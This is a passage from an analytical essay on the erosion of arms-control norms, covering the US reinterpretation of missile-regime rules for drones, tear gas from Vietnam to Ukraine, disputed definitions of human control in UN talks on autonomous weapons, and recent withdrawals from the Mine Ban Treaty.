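| US policy, 2020 | Case by case | Strong presumption of denial | Strong presumption of denial |
| US policy, September 2025 | Reviewed like a fighter aircraft | Reviewed like a fighter aircraft | Strong presumption of denial |

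The middle column shows how one interpretation makes the next easier. In 2020 Ford reassured readers that advanced combat drones would remain "effectively non-exportable except on rare occasions". By November 2025 General Atomics, the Reaper's manufacturer, was in talks with Saudi Arabia over up to 200 of its Gambit drones, jets designed to fly alongside manned fighters, according to Army Recognition's *General Atomics confirms talks with Saudi Arabia* (2025). The talks had not produced a sale, but the 2020 policy was supposed to keep such aircraft under the strict rule.

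American law still uses the regime's threshold elsewhere, in a rule about civilian drones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) let close allies buy long-range cargo and crop-spraying drones without individual licences, but excluded any that could carry 500 kg for 300 km.

### Sales, rivals and objections

General Atomics had the most obvious commercial interest. A company spokesman told Breaking Defense (2025) in May that a Saudi package could include as many as 200 of its aircraft and would, by the company's estimate, create 46,000 American jobs. Reuters expected the September change to allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9s to Saudi Arabia and to help the United Arab Emirates and Eastern European countries that had struggled to buy them.

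The sales so far are weak evidence that the new definition made the difference. The United States approved eight MQ-9Bs, the newer export model, for Qatar in March 2025, six months before the change. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the $1.96 billion package, which includes weapons and support, would be the first sale of the type to the Middle East. The Emirates had been waiting since 2020 for up to 18 drones, despite the policy adopted that year. Their request was part of a $23 billion deal that also included F-35 fighters, so the missile regime was probably not the only obstacle.

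Customers kept buying in 2026. In July, Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI* put the MQ-9B deals already signed at $12 billion. In August, India agreed to lease two for its navy (Jacob, 2026, *India signs Rs 1,943 crore deal to lease two MQ-9B Sea Guardians*). Neither the total nor the lease shows which deals the old reading would have ruled out. Saudi Arabia is a better test because its request was large and Reuters tied it directly to the change, but in November 2025 GA-ASI still described the Saudi talks as ongoing.

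The clearest objection came from the members who had withheld consent before 2020. Their refusal kept the shared text unchanged but could not stop Washington from reading it differently. Janes reported that the American government invited every member to join it "in adopting this new standard". Whether other members adopted it matters more for the norm than any one American sale, but outsiders can't easily find out. Ford noted that members had rarely disclosed when they thought the presumption had been overcome.

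### When the text is out of date

Supporters of the new readings argue that exports from outside the regime had already made the rule ineffective. China is not a member and sells large armed drones without the conditions on use that Washington attaches. The Washington Institute, a think tank, argued that American restraint had let China, Türkiye and others win sales and influence, though it also wanted updated non-proliferation standards and robust safeguards. On this view, the United States had given up customers and a say in how they used their drones, while doing very little to stop the drones from spreading.

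That argument is serious for China but weaker for Türkiye, which an anonymous American official named alongside China as the rival to beat. World of Aviation lists Türkiye as a member of the regime. Karako's paper blames the regime for Ukraine flying Turkish Bayraktar drones rather than American ones when Russia invaded in 2022. But the Bayraktar TB2 carries far less than 500 kg, so Türkiye could sell it outside Category I, and the United States could have offered something similar. In 2025 Reuters gave another reason Washington was not sending Kyiv its large drones, the fear that Russia might capture the technology.

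The argument from technology is better. The 500 kg threshold reflected the weight of a crude nuclear bomb, and nobody would choose a slow, conspicuous Reaper to deliver one. The regime's broad wording also used to obstruct exports of missile defences, because a large interceptor uses a booster that could power an attacking missile. Karako compares such rules to the 1907 declaration against dropping explosives from balloons, which aeroplanes made obsolete within a few years and which still binds the United States on paper. Ford warned that institutions unable to bend "risk shattering". Officials who have to enforce a limit they think pointless may also take the sensible limits beside it less seriously.

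Exempting manned aircraft is also inconsistent. An F-16 can carry a heavier load than a Reaper and fly faster, yet the regime has never covered it. At CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025) discussion, Karako pointed out that fighter exports still face conditions on human rights and the protection of technology, so treating drones the same way would not leave drone exports unrestricted.

But Ford's case deals almost entirely with nuclear weapons, and the guidelines also cover chemical and biological ones. The speed test fits the nuclear purpose but not the other two, because a slow aircraft could be well suited to spraying chemical or biological agents. The Commerce Department's 2026 rule still applies missile-technology controls to drones that can spray more than 20 litres, although it makes many of them easier for close allies to buy.

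A government with a good case for loosening a limit can also change it openly. The United States did this with South Korea, whose missiles it had restricted by agreement since 1979. The two governments raised the permitted range from 180 km to 300 km and then 800 km, and dropped the limits in 2021. Everyone could see what had changed and who had agreed to it. Agreement was easier between two governments than it would be among the 35 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which include Russia. Those members may never reach a consensus, and it is fair to ask how long one of them should wait for it.

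At the same event another panellist, Heather Williams, anticipated critics who would call the change "yet another guardrail that's coming down". Karako agreed that it was, said the United States was not walking away "just yet", and suggested that perhaps it should. His paper recommends presuming approval for close allies. The State Department was still in an application dispute over which weapons the presumption of denial covers, but some of the department's supporters had moved on to a validity dispute over whether that presumption should exist.

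### Tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam

The missile regime narrowed through a number and a category, while the argument over tear gas began with the word "other". The 1925 Geneva Protocol covers "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", which includes tear gas if read broadly. But the equally authentic French text has "similaires" in place of "other", which suggests that the protocol covers only gases that resemble the poisonous ones.

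In Vietnam, American troops used CS, a tear gas spread as powder or smoke that burns the eyes and lungs, to drive fighters out of tunnels and bunkers. Aircraft sprayed herbicides to destroy crops and the forest that hid enemy troops. The United States had not yet joined the Protocol, but it said that it supported the ban's aims and that the ban did not cover tear gas or herbicides. It could therefore condemn chemical warfare while continuing to use both.

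The best argument for this position was humanitarian. Police forces use tear gas on their own citizens, so it seems strange to forbid a soldier to use it on an enemy he may lawfully shoot. A soldier who can clear a cave with CS may not need to throw in an explosive grenade, which could kill civilians sheltering inside. But in practice, armies also used the gas to force people into the open and then shot or shelled them. Soldiers under attack also can't stop to identify a gas, so they may respond with something deadlier.

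President Nixon renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals in November 1969. Winston Lord, then on the White House staff, wrote in a memo that the announcement had helped American diplomats at the UN, but that tear gas and herbicides remained the "stickiest problem". On 16 December the General Assembly adopted a resolution declaring that the international ban on chemical weapons covered any chemical used in war for its toxic effects on people, animals or plants. The vote, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Question of chemical and bacteriological (biological) weapons* (1969), was 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions. Australia, which had troops in Vietnam, and Portugal joined the United States in opposing it.

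The assembly rejected this reading by 80 votes to 3, but almost a third of those taking part abstained, and the assembly's resolutions can't bind states on such a question. The reading also spread to Britain. Police had begun using CS in Northern Ireland, and in 1970 the British government told Parliament that it regarded CS as outside the Protocol.

The United States joined the Protocol in 1975 without accepting the assembly's interpretation. Instead, President Gerald Ford's Executive Order 11850, issued that April, gave up most of the disputed conduct as national policy. It renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation in and immediately around American bases. It also renounced the first use of riot-control agents such as tear gas in war, except "in defensive military modes to save lives". The order's examples include controlling rioting prisoners of war, rescuing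 downed aircrew, and responding when an enemy uses civilians to screen an attack. The president must approve any such use in advance. Driving soldiers out of a bunker to shoot them would not fit these exceptions.

The public argument probably helped produce this restraint, since the American government offered the renunciation while trying to get the Protocol through the Senate. But the government kept its legal reading, so a later president could withdraw the policy without leaving the treaty.

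### A ban that names tear gas

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly bans its parties from using riot-control agents "as a method of warfare", but lets police keep using them. It defines these agents as chemicals, outside its lists of controlled substances, that quickly irritate or disable people and whose effects soon wear off. A party can no longer argue that tear gas is too mild to be covered, as the United States and Britain had argued about the 1925 Geneva Protocol.

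The convention never defines a "method of warfare", so part of the old argument remained unsettled. When the Senate approved the convention in 1997, it required the president to preserve Executive Order 11850. The United States holds that a purely defensive use, such as in a rescue, is not a method of warfare. A government that reads the phrase strictly would object to tear gas in any rescue under enemy fire. The dispute is much narrower than it was in 1969, since both readings forbid gas attacks on enemy trenches.

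The convention's preamble recognises an existing prohibition on using herbicides in war, but its definition of toxic chemicals covers harm to humans and animals, not plants. The drafters therefore wrote the assembly's 1969 interpretation on tear gas firmly into the new treaty, but left herbicides mostly to older rules.

### CS grenades in Ukraine

The kind of tear gas use that the United States had defended in Vietnam recurred in Ukraine, this time under the new wording. OPCW inspectors reported on evidence from the front three times between November 2024 and June 2025. Ukraine held the samples and asked for help analysing them.

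In the first report, OPCW (2024) inspectors found CS in a grenade from a trench and in the soil beside it. Two laboratories had tested the samples independently. The second report covered three incidents in October 2024 near the villages of Mariivka and Illinka. All the grenades collected from dugouts at an observation post and a resting position contained CS or related compounds (OPCW, 2025). For the third, OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025), inspectors found CS in seven samples: two grenade shells, two of soil, two of vegetation and the remains of a drone, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples*.

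The locations matter as much as the chemistry because the exception for law enforcement can't plausibly apply in a front-line dugout. The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, responded to the second report by calling on states to uphold "the global norm against chemical weapons", in a statement from the OPCW (2025).

The reports did not name the user. Ukraine had requested technical assistance, a narrower procedure than a formal investigation of alleged use. Russia and Ukraine accused each other of using chemical weapons (The Moscow Times, 2025), but other evidence points to Russia. The University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents* describes a Russian battalion commander who claimed in May 2023 that he had dropped chemical grenades on Ukrainian soldiers. It also cites a June 2024 statement in which the United States announced sanctions on Russian government bodies and companies.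 The United States had determined that Russia had used riot-control agents as a method of warfare, along with chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War.

The United States was now punishing conduct much like its own in Vietnam. It had since limited its own use of these chemicals and joined a treaty that names them, so the punishment was less hypocritical than it sounds. The punishment also suggests how far the narrow reading had lost ground. The main dispute over CS in Ukraine has been about who used it, not whether the rule covers it.

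But clearer wording has not stopped the attacks. Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session* reported that Ukraine told an OPCW session in early 2026 of more than 12,500 incidents involving Russian munitions with hazardous chemicals. That count comes from one side in the war, and in three visits the inspectors confirmed the chemical at only a handful of sites.

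## Commitments to human control over weapons

Governments have not yet agreed on a rule for how much a person must decide when a weapon attacks. Nearly every government says it supports human control, but each has its own phrase for it, and most of the phrases appear only in national policies or political declarations. The Geneva Protocol and the missile regime had agreed texts before any government read them narrowly. Here, a government can use the definition route earlier, while the rule is still being drafted, by pressing for wording that leaves its own weapons out.

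### Four versions of human control

Some weapons have picked their own targets for decades. Since 1980, the Phalanx gun on warships has been able to detect an incoming missile and fire at it without waiting for a sailor, who would be too slow. Few governments object to this. The dispute is over weapons that spend longer searching wider areas that contain people and vehicles.

Campaigners want "meaningful human control" over weapons. The British organisation Article 36 popularised the phrase in 2013, and the International Committee of the Red Cross now uses it. The standard requires a person to understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough to foresee what it will hit, and to make a real decision about that particular attack. Nobody has settled how much foresight is enough. The Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and limiting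 the rest by area, duration and type of target.

The United States prefers the word "judgment". Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that a commander also exercises judgment in deciding where, when and why to launch a weapon, so the requirement doesn't mean steering it by hand. The directive bans no type of weapon. Most new weapons that can select and engage targets without an operator must pass review by senior officials before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

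China has at times supported a ban, but only on a narrow class of autonomous weapons. In working papers from 2018 and 2022, it described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, has no human control at any point in its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of circumstances and targets, and teaches itself behaviour beyond what people expected. China calls an autonomous weapon acceptable if people keep it under control and can suspend it at any time.

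Russia accepts the principle of human control but wants to decide for itself what that requires. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate called human control important but said the "specific forms and methods" should be left to states, according to a machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He saw no convincing case for new limits and said autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat who was blunter in 2023, acknowledging that many delegations put human control first and adding, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different."

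### A drone that loses its link

These phrases are easier to compare when applied to the same weapon. Suppose a pilot is flying an explosive drone by video link and enemy jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre. Two physically identical drones could respond differently. One, which I'll call the tracking drone, keeps in view a particular truck that the pilot had already marked and steers into it. The other, the hunting drone, had been sent by its pilot to a stretch of road, where it looks for anything resembling a military truck and attacks the first one it finds.

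| Standard | Tracking drone | Hunting drone |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control, as the Red Cross interprets it | Allowed | Allowed only within tight limits on area, time and targets, and banned if it hunts people |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Allowed without senior review | Allowed after senior review |
| China's "unacceptable" category | Not banned | Not banned |
| Russia's position | Allowed | Allowed, with whatever control Russia considers sufficient |

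The American directive explicitly says that if an unmanned weapon has skipped the senior review and loses communications, it may attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The tracking drone meets this condition but the hunting drone does not, so the hunting drone needs the review. If it passes, the military can use it in war.

The hunting drone is clearly lethal under China's criteria, and nobody can stop it after the link fails. But it attacks only things that look like military trucks, and it doesn't learn. China's definition of an unacceptable weapon requires all five features, so the drone isn't unacceptable. It isn't clearly acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. Few armies would want a weapon that met all five criteria, since it might attack its owners, so China would give up almost nothing by accepting a ban on such weapons. Defenders of the definition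 can fairly reply that a ban on the worst weapons is easier to agree on than a general ban, and that China has not presented its list as final.

Russia's own working papers also limit the term to unmanned machines "other than ordnance". A drone that blows itself up on its target is arguably ordnance, and on that reading neither drone counts as an autonomous weapon.

The three governments with the most to gain from drones that hunt for targets all permit them, and each can truthfully say it favours human judgment or control. None of them has accepted a rule, so none is evading one in Búzás's sense.

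### Declarations with fewer signatures

In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding list of good practices. The first version included a statement that states should keep human control over all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The final version, which the United States published that November with other governments' endorsements, omitted this statement. Nearly 60 governments had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024.

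The commitment to human control over nuclear weapons soon reappeared in other documents. In September 2024, the second international summit on responsible military AI, held in Seoul, included it in its Blueprint for Action. Hiebert reports that more than 60 countries signed, including the United States. China did not, although it had endorsed the declaration from the first summit in The Hague. In November 2024, after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, both governments announced that people must keep control of any decision to fire a nuclear weapon.

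The commitment to keep the decision to fire under human control is the firmest in this field, since two rivals made it in nearly the same words. But it is very narrow, because it does not cover the software that warns of an attack or recommends a response, and a president with six minutes to decide might depend heavily on both. Neither side can check the other's compliance. The promise was also easy to make, because no leader is known to want a machine to make this decision.

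The third summit, in Spain in February 2026, produced Pathways to Action, a text meant to put the earlier principles into practice. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed, according to Hiebert, and China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused. The fall from about 60 signatories to 35 exaggerates the loss of support, because a practical text is harder to sign than a general one. The American refusal is better evidence of that loss, because the United States had signed in 2024, though under a different president.

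A month before the summit, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo setting out the Pentagon's AI strategy. The memo called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to AI and for using AI agents in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it. The memo doesn't repeal Directive 3000.09, and an agent that speeds up those steps can still leave the decision to an officer. But the directive's main safeguard is a slow review by senior officials, which is easy to call a bureaucratic barrier. Hegseth can also rewrite the directive on his own authority, as he did with the landmine policy.

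### The text that Geneva agreed

The most serious attempt at a shared definition took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict landmines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. They began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. From 2024, a Group of Governmental Experts led by the Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, worked through successive drafts of a possible agreement.

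The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Delegates worried about the word "identify", which an earlier version had left out. If a weapon has to perform all three tasks, a government might argue that a person who tells it what kind of object to look for has done the identifying, so the weapon isn't autonomous. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair addressed this concern by adding a paragraph under which a weapon still meets the definition even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

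The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript from that day, the chair said the group understood the definition to depend on "what a system is capable of doing" and had declined to go by a weapon's purpose or primary function. He added that personnel have determined the targets if they pick out a particular enemy formation themselves, but that a weapon falls under the definition if they give it a category, such as armoured vehicles, and it selects which ones to attack.

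This definition therefore covers the hunting drone but not the tracking drone. It covers any drone that can hunt, even if the pilot always marks the target first. Governments would find it much harder to escape than the missile regime's strictest category.

The rules attached to the definition were weakened more than the definition itself. The December draft recommended limiting where, for how long and against what types of target an autonomous weapon could operate. It also recommended restricting these weapons to "military objects", which on a strict reading excludes soldiers as targets. By September several safeguards had gone. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had made "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. France listed some of what was missing, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a system's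 ability to change its own mission parameters, and technical details of testing. Panama regretted the loss of the practical guidance on applying human control and of the ethical considerations.

The missing rule on modifications matters most for the two drones. A manufacturer may be able to turn a tracking drone into a hunting drone with a software update. The December draft included a rule that states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Without that rule, a drone could pass its legal review as a tracker, which the definition doesn't cover, and begin hunting later. The United States also listed the review of modifications among the issues that needed more time, so the omission may reflect technical disagreement as well as reluctance to accept limits.

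The wording on control changed too. The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". When American diplomats praised the September report, they spoke of "control and human judgment". In that order, "human" modifies only "judgment", the word in the Pentagon's directive. France and Italy still described the result as human control, and Italy added that people could exercise it directly or indirectly. Türkiye put on record that the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, and said the references to control created no new legal standard.

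EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether this was "Consensus Without Agreement". The phrase fits the outcome on human control. Thirty days of formal meetings produced a definition clear enough to tell which drones qualify, but a duty of control that each delegation could describe in its own way. These results may be connected, because governments can accept a broad definition if meeting it has few consequences. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the group's report didn't fully reflect its progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

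### A mandate without a decision on legal force

Support for such a treaty was growing. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the draft.

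WOZ's *Killerroboter* (2026) reports that at the start of talks on autonomous weapons, Russia demanded a change to the procedural rules that would have stopped observers such as the European Union from speaking. The talks therefore moved into informal sessions closed to the public. At a reception on the first evening, the Swiss diplomat Reto Wollenmann was already showing colleagues a compromise under which states would open the way to negotiations and decide later whether the result should be legally or only politically binding.

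The final decision was close to that. The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and its members will then decide whether to make it legally binding. Jurist reports that opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States wanted voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. That law forbids indiscriminate attacks, whether a person or a machine aims the weapon. Supporters of a treaty replied that the law's drafters had not designed it for machines that choose targets.

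Stop Killer Robots counts 98 supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Even if all 98 belong to the convention, 30 members are not among them, and a single objection would have been enough to block an agreement.

Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both had a point, since the group now has to draft an instrument rather than merely discuss its elements, but governments that oppose binding rules have gained two more years and can still reject them in 2028. Wollenmann defended the forum as one of the last in humanitarian law where the United States, China and Russia still work together,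 but admitted that diplomacy was lagging behind the technology.

### Norms made by use

The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss think this lag shapes the rules as well as delaying them, because armed forces create norms by developing, testing and using weapons. Each time officers accept a certain division of work between person and machine, that division looks a little more normal, and diplomats later write rules around what armies already do. On this account, procurement officials or air-defence crews may make the decisive choices about human control without intending to set a precedent.

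Bode and her colleagues use air defence as their main example. Crews have worked with automated missile systems for decades and formally keep the decision to fire, but they may have only seconds to question what the computer shows them. In 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border mistook a British Tornado for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members, even though a person was in charge of the battery. Bode and her colleagues argue that such systems have gradually lowered the standard for adequate human control, because armies blamed individual accidents on human error and kept the same arrangement.

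WOZ reports that the United States selected about 1,000 targets with the help of AI in the first 24 hours of its 2026 attack on Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many analysts can work at once, so the rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target, but the total does show how much checking had to fit into one day. One target was a girls' school in Minab, where more than 168 people died, according to the monitoring group Airwars. The American military has investigated but not published its findings, so the public doesn't know whether AI contributed to the mistake. In any case, software that proposes targets for officers to approve falls outside the Geneva definition, which covers only weapons that attack without an operator's intervention.

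The theory explains some features of the negotiations well, such as Türkiye's position. In 2021 UN investigators reported that forces allied with Libya's government had used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating troops the year before. They described it as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator, a "fire, forget and find" capability. They did not establish that it had killed anyone in that mode, and the manufacturer has said an operator decides on attacks. Five years later Türkiye told the Geneva group that human control need not be constant or direct, an interpretation that a maker of such drones would want.

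Common practice doesn't always become an accepted norm. Armies laid landmines for most of the twentieth century, yet most governments banned them. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test also counts against a simple version of the argument. The test depends on whether people still call the conduct wrong, and nearly 100 governments have just asked for binding rules on these weapons or shown they are open to them. Secret practice can't easily create a shared expectation either, because other governments can't accept what they don't know about. Practice probably has most influence where it is visible, useful and attached to a sympathetic cause, as it is in Ukraine.

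### Autonomy in Ukraine's war

Jamming in Ukraine made it common for drones to lose contact with their operators. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that software that guides a drone through the last stretch of its flight could raise the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the software would cut the number of drones an army needs per hit from about seven to fewer than one and a half. Because drones that miss can hit bystanders, the software may protect civilians as well as save money.

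Foreign suppliers helped meet the demand. In July 2025 the American company Auterion announced that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. According to the company, a drone fitted with one of these kits follows a target that the pilot has chosen, which makes it a tracking drone. Some Ukrainian systems may go further. The developer Saker said in 2023 that its Scout drone had, on a small scale, found and attacked targets without an operator. Ukraine has also invited foreign companies to test their weapons at the front, which lets the companies learn from a war that their own governments are not fighting.

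For the United States, this only weakly resembles the partner route. Washington has promised only that its designs will allow appropriate human judgment and that officials will review certain weapons. A tracking kit wouldn't need that review even in an American unit. The directive also leaves foreign sales to the usual export procedures. S is already low in the earlier blame formula, so a supporter gains little by having someone else take the blame.

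Germany had more to lose because the coalition that took office in 2021 had rejected lethal autonomous weapons that were completely removed from human control. It later paid the German company Helsing for thousands of AI-guided strike drones for Ukraine. Helsing says that a person makes the critical decisions. If so, Germany kept both the wording and the purpose of its promise. But the word "completely" would have let it send weapons with much less human control, and a German official in Berlin would find it hard to tell which setting a Ukrainian crew was using. After an attack, investigators may find little in the wreckage to show whether a drone was tracking a target chosen by a person or hunting for its own. The probability of detection, p in the formula, is therefore low for every state, whether or not it acts through a partner.

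Ukraine has a strong argument for using autonomous drones. It is defending itself against an invader that jams its drones and is developing autonomous ones too. Once the link is lost, the pilot can no longer control the drone, and without software it drifts or crashes. The argument is strongest for drones that only track a target, because a person has already chosen it. It is weaker for drones that hunt for their own targets, because the software may mistake a civilian truck for an army one when nobody can call off the attack.

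The effect on a future norm depends on whether tracking or hunting becomes ordinary. If governments conclude from the use of tens of thousands of tracking drones that a person should always choose the specific target, the war will have produced a workable definition of "meaningful human control". If crews switch to hunting because it needs fewer pilots, the governments that helped pay for the drones will find it awkward to ban them.

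### Erosion or failure to form

States have never agreed to ban autonomous weapons, so a government that fields a hunting drone in 2026 is not eroding a ban, though it may be helping to prevent one.

A weaker norm does exist, however, and it could erode. In 2019 the convention's members endorsed a set of guiding principles, including one that people must remain responsible for decisions on using weapons because accountability can't pass to machines. Russia, China and the United States all accepted it. None has since claimed that a machine may decide by itself, and even Russia presents its objections as being about who defines control. These disputes are about how to apply the principle, so its validity is largely intact. But its content has weakened, because the United States no longer signs the summit texts and the Geneva group dropped safeguards that were in its draft nine months earlier.

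A few months of evidence is not enough to call this erosion. The dropped clauses were only drafts, not commitments, so their removal is better evidence that a norm failed to form. The American withdrawal from the summit process is closer to erosion, because the United States had endorsed the 2024 text and then declined to develop it further. Meanwhile, support has risen among countries that don't lead in military AI. These countries are easier to persuade because many of them have no such weapons to give up, but stigma against landmines and cluster munitions also grew first among governments that could do without them.

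A norm's failure to form can do as much damage as its erosion and is harder to protest against. When the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine, critics could point to a treaty and a long record of casualties, and Biden felt obliged to explain himself. A government that fields a hunting drone has no comparable obligation to explain. Under the September text, it can say that it exercises control and human judgment, and critics have no agreed standard for disputing that. But if either Washington or Beijing let a machine decide to fire nuclear weapons and the other found out, anyone could call it a violation of their promise without needing an agreed definition.

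## Pointing to others' conduct: landmines and nuclear tests

Ukraine argues for autonomous drones partly by pointing to Russia's conduct. Governments have also used this kind of argument to leave or suspend rules they had accepted. They say that someone else has already abandoned restraint, so following the rule now only helps those who don't.

Pointing to another state's conduct is a stronger excuse if the claim is true and the accused state had accepted the rule. Iran had about as strong a form of this defence as there is, because Iraq had used gas first and belonged to the Geneva Protocol, which worked like a contract. Russia lays antipersonnel mines but never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, so it broke no promise under it, and a member that points to Russia has to explain what has changed since it signed. Other claims may be false or impossible for outsiders to check, but an unproven accusation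 can do as much damage as a true one if enough governments act on it.

### A ban with no exception for enemies

The Mine Ban Treaty covers mines that go off when a person steps on them or comes near. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it in Ottawa, and it took effect in March 1999 (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their land within ten. Ninety-four countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. The treaty allows mines that only a vehicle sets off and mines that a soldier fires by remote control.

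An enemy's behaviour doesn't release a member from these duties. The general law of treaties lets a state suspend a treaty after another party seriously breaks it, but Russia never joined the mine ban treaty. This right to suspend also doesn't cover provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, which arguably include the mine ban.

A member that wants mines therefore has to leave the treaty. Article 20 requires it to notify the other parties and the UN Security Council and to explain its reasons in full. The withdrawal takes effect six months later or, if the country is at war by then, when the war ends. Without that limit, an army could drop the ban as soon as the ban hindered it.

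### Five of Russia's neighbours leave

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026. All five governments cited regional security.

Their case is serious. Russia has used antipersonnel mines throughout its invasion of Ukraine, so in a war with a treaty member, only Russia would have them. Global Rift quotes Ukraine's foreign ministry, which calls this "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". The five countries have far fewer soldiers than Russia, and Finland alone shares more than 1,300 km of border with it. Minefields slow infantry, let a small force hold a long line and give allies time to arrive. Anti-vehicle mines alone are a poor substitute because enemy soldiers can walk up and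 remove them. A defender can also map its minefields and clear them after the war, and most of the civilians at risk would be citizens of the country that chose to lay them. A government may even deter an attack just by storing mines, and never have to lay any.

The wartime limit on withdrawal was meant to keep armies inside the treaty during wars, but it also gives the most frightened members a reason to leave while they are still at peace. A government that waits until Russian troops cross the border can no longer get out.

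Russia was already outside the treaty when each of these governments joined, so they can't present its refusal to join as new. They have since come to think a Russian attack much more likely. That is a good reason to reconsider a defence policy but a more awkward reason to leave this treaty, because its members promised to give up mines in war, and a promise that lasts only while war seems unlikely won't protect many people. The governments that are leaving can answer that the drafters included a right to withdraw for this kind of judgement.

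They also used it openly, which gave the other members six months to argue with them. Abramson reports that at the treaty's December 2025 meeting, the members expressed "regret" and called the exits a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Human Rights Watch counted at least 22 member states that had voiced deep concern. That is fewer than half the number that formally condemned Lithuania's earlier exit from the cluster munitions convention, though the two counts may not measure exactly the same thing.

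The larger danger to the norm is that other members will copy Finland's justification. Many have a hostile or unpredictable neighbour outside the treaty and could now make the same argument, but so far they haven't. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts membership at 162 in November 2026, down from 166 a year earlier, because five states left and Lebanon joined, even though its neighbour Israel never has. The leavers themselves may provide stronger evidence of erosion, because Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines as well as keeping the option to use them.

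### American mines and Ukraine's suspension

In November 2024, and again in December, the United States announced that it would give Ukraine antipersonnel mines. *Landmine Monitor 2025*, an annual survey, notes that this seemingly reversed an American export moratorium dating from 1992. American officials stressed that the mines were "non-persistent". Their fuzes run on batteries that die within hours or weeks, after which the mines can no longer go off as designed.

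The "non-persistent" label addresses a real concern, because a mine that stops working after two weeks is much less likely to kill a farmer twenty years later. But the treaty bans any mine that its victim sets off, however long it lasts. Either a soldier or a child can set off a live mine, and a clearance team can't safely assume that every battery has died. The label had helped to justify an exception for one partner, but Hegseth's memo of December 2025 let combatant commanders decide where and when to use non-persistent mines, with no geographic limit.

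The United States had never joined the treaty, so the transfer broke none of its treaty obligations. Ukraine had joined, and it breached the treaty by requesting and accepting weapons it had promised never to acquire. Human Rights Watch also found growing signs in photographs and videos that Ukrainian forces were laying mines, though the scale was unclear, and Ukraine was still investigating reports that its troops had used them around Izium in 2022.

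Ukraine later tried to reconcile its conduct with the treaty. The Burmese broadcaster DVB reported that Ukraine announced its withdrawal on 29 June 2025. A withdrawal could not have taken effect during the war, and on 21 July Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty instead. Several states lodged objections with the UN. Switzerland's government decided in October to object too, according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025). The treaty's members then collectively rejected the suspension in December.

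Ukraine's best argument is about fairness. Estonia may now lawfully prepare minefields in case it is invaded, while Ukraine, which has already been invaded, may not lay them. It is hard to tell soldiers in a trench that their government should have given notice of withdrawal in 2021. But the other members have good reason to refuse Ukraine a suspension, even if they sympathise. If any member could suspend the ban when attacked, it would apply mainly in peacetime, when armies have little reason to lay mines.

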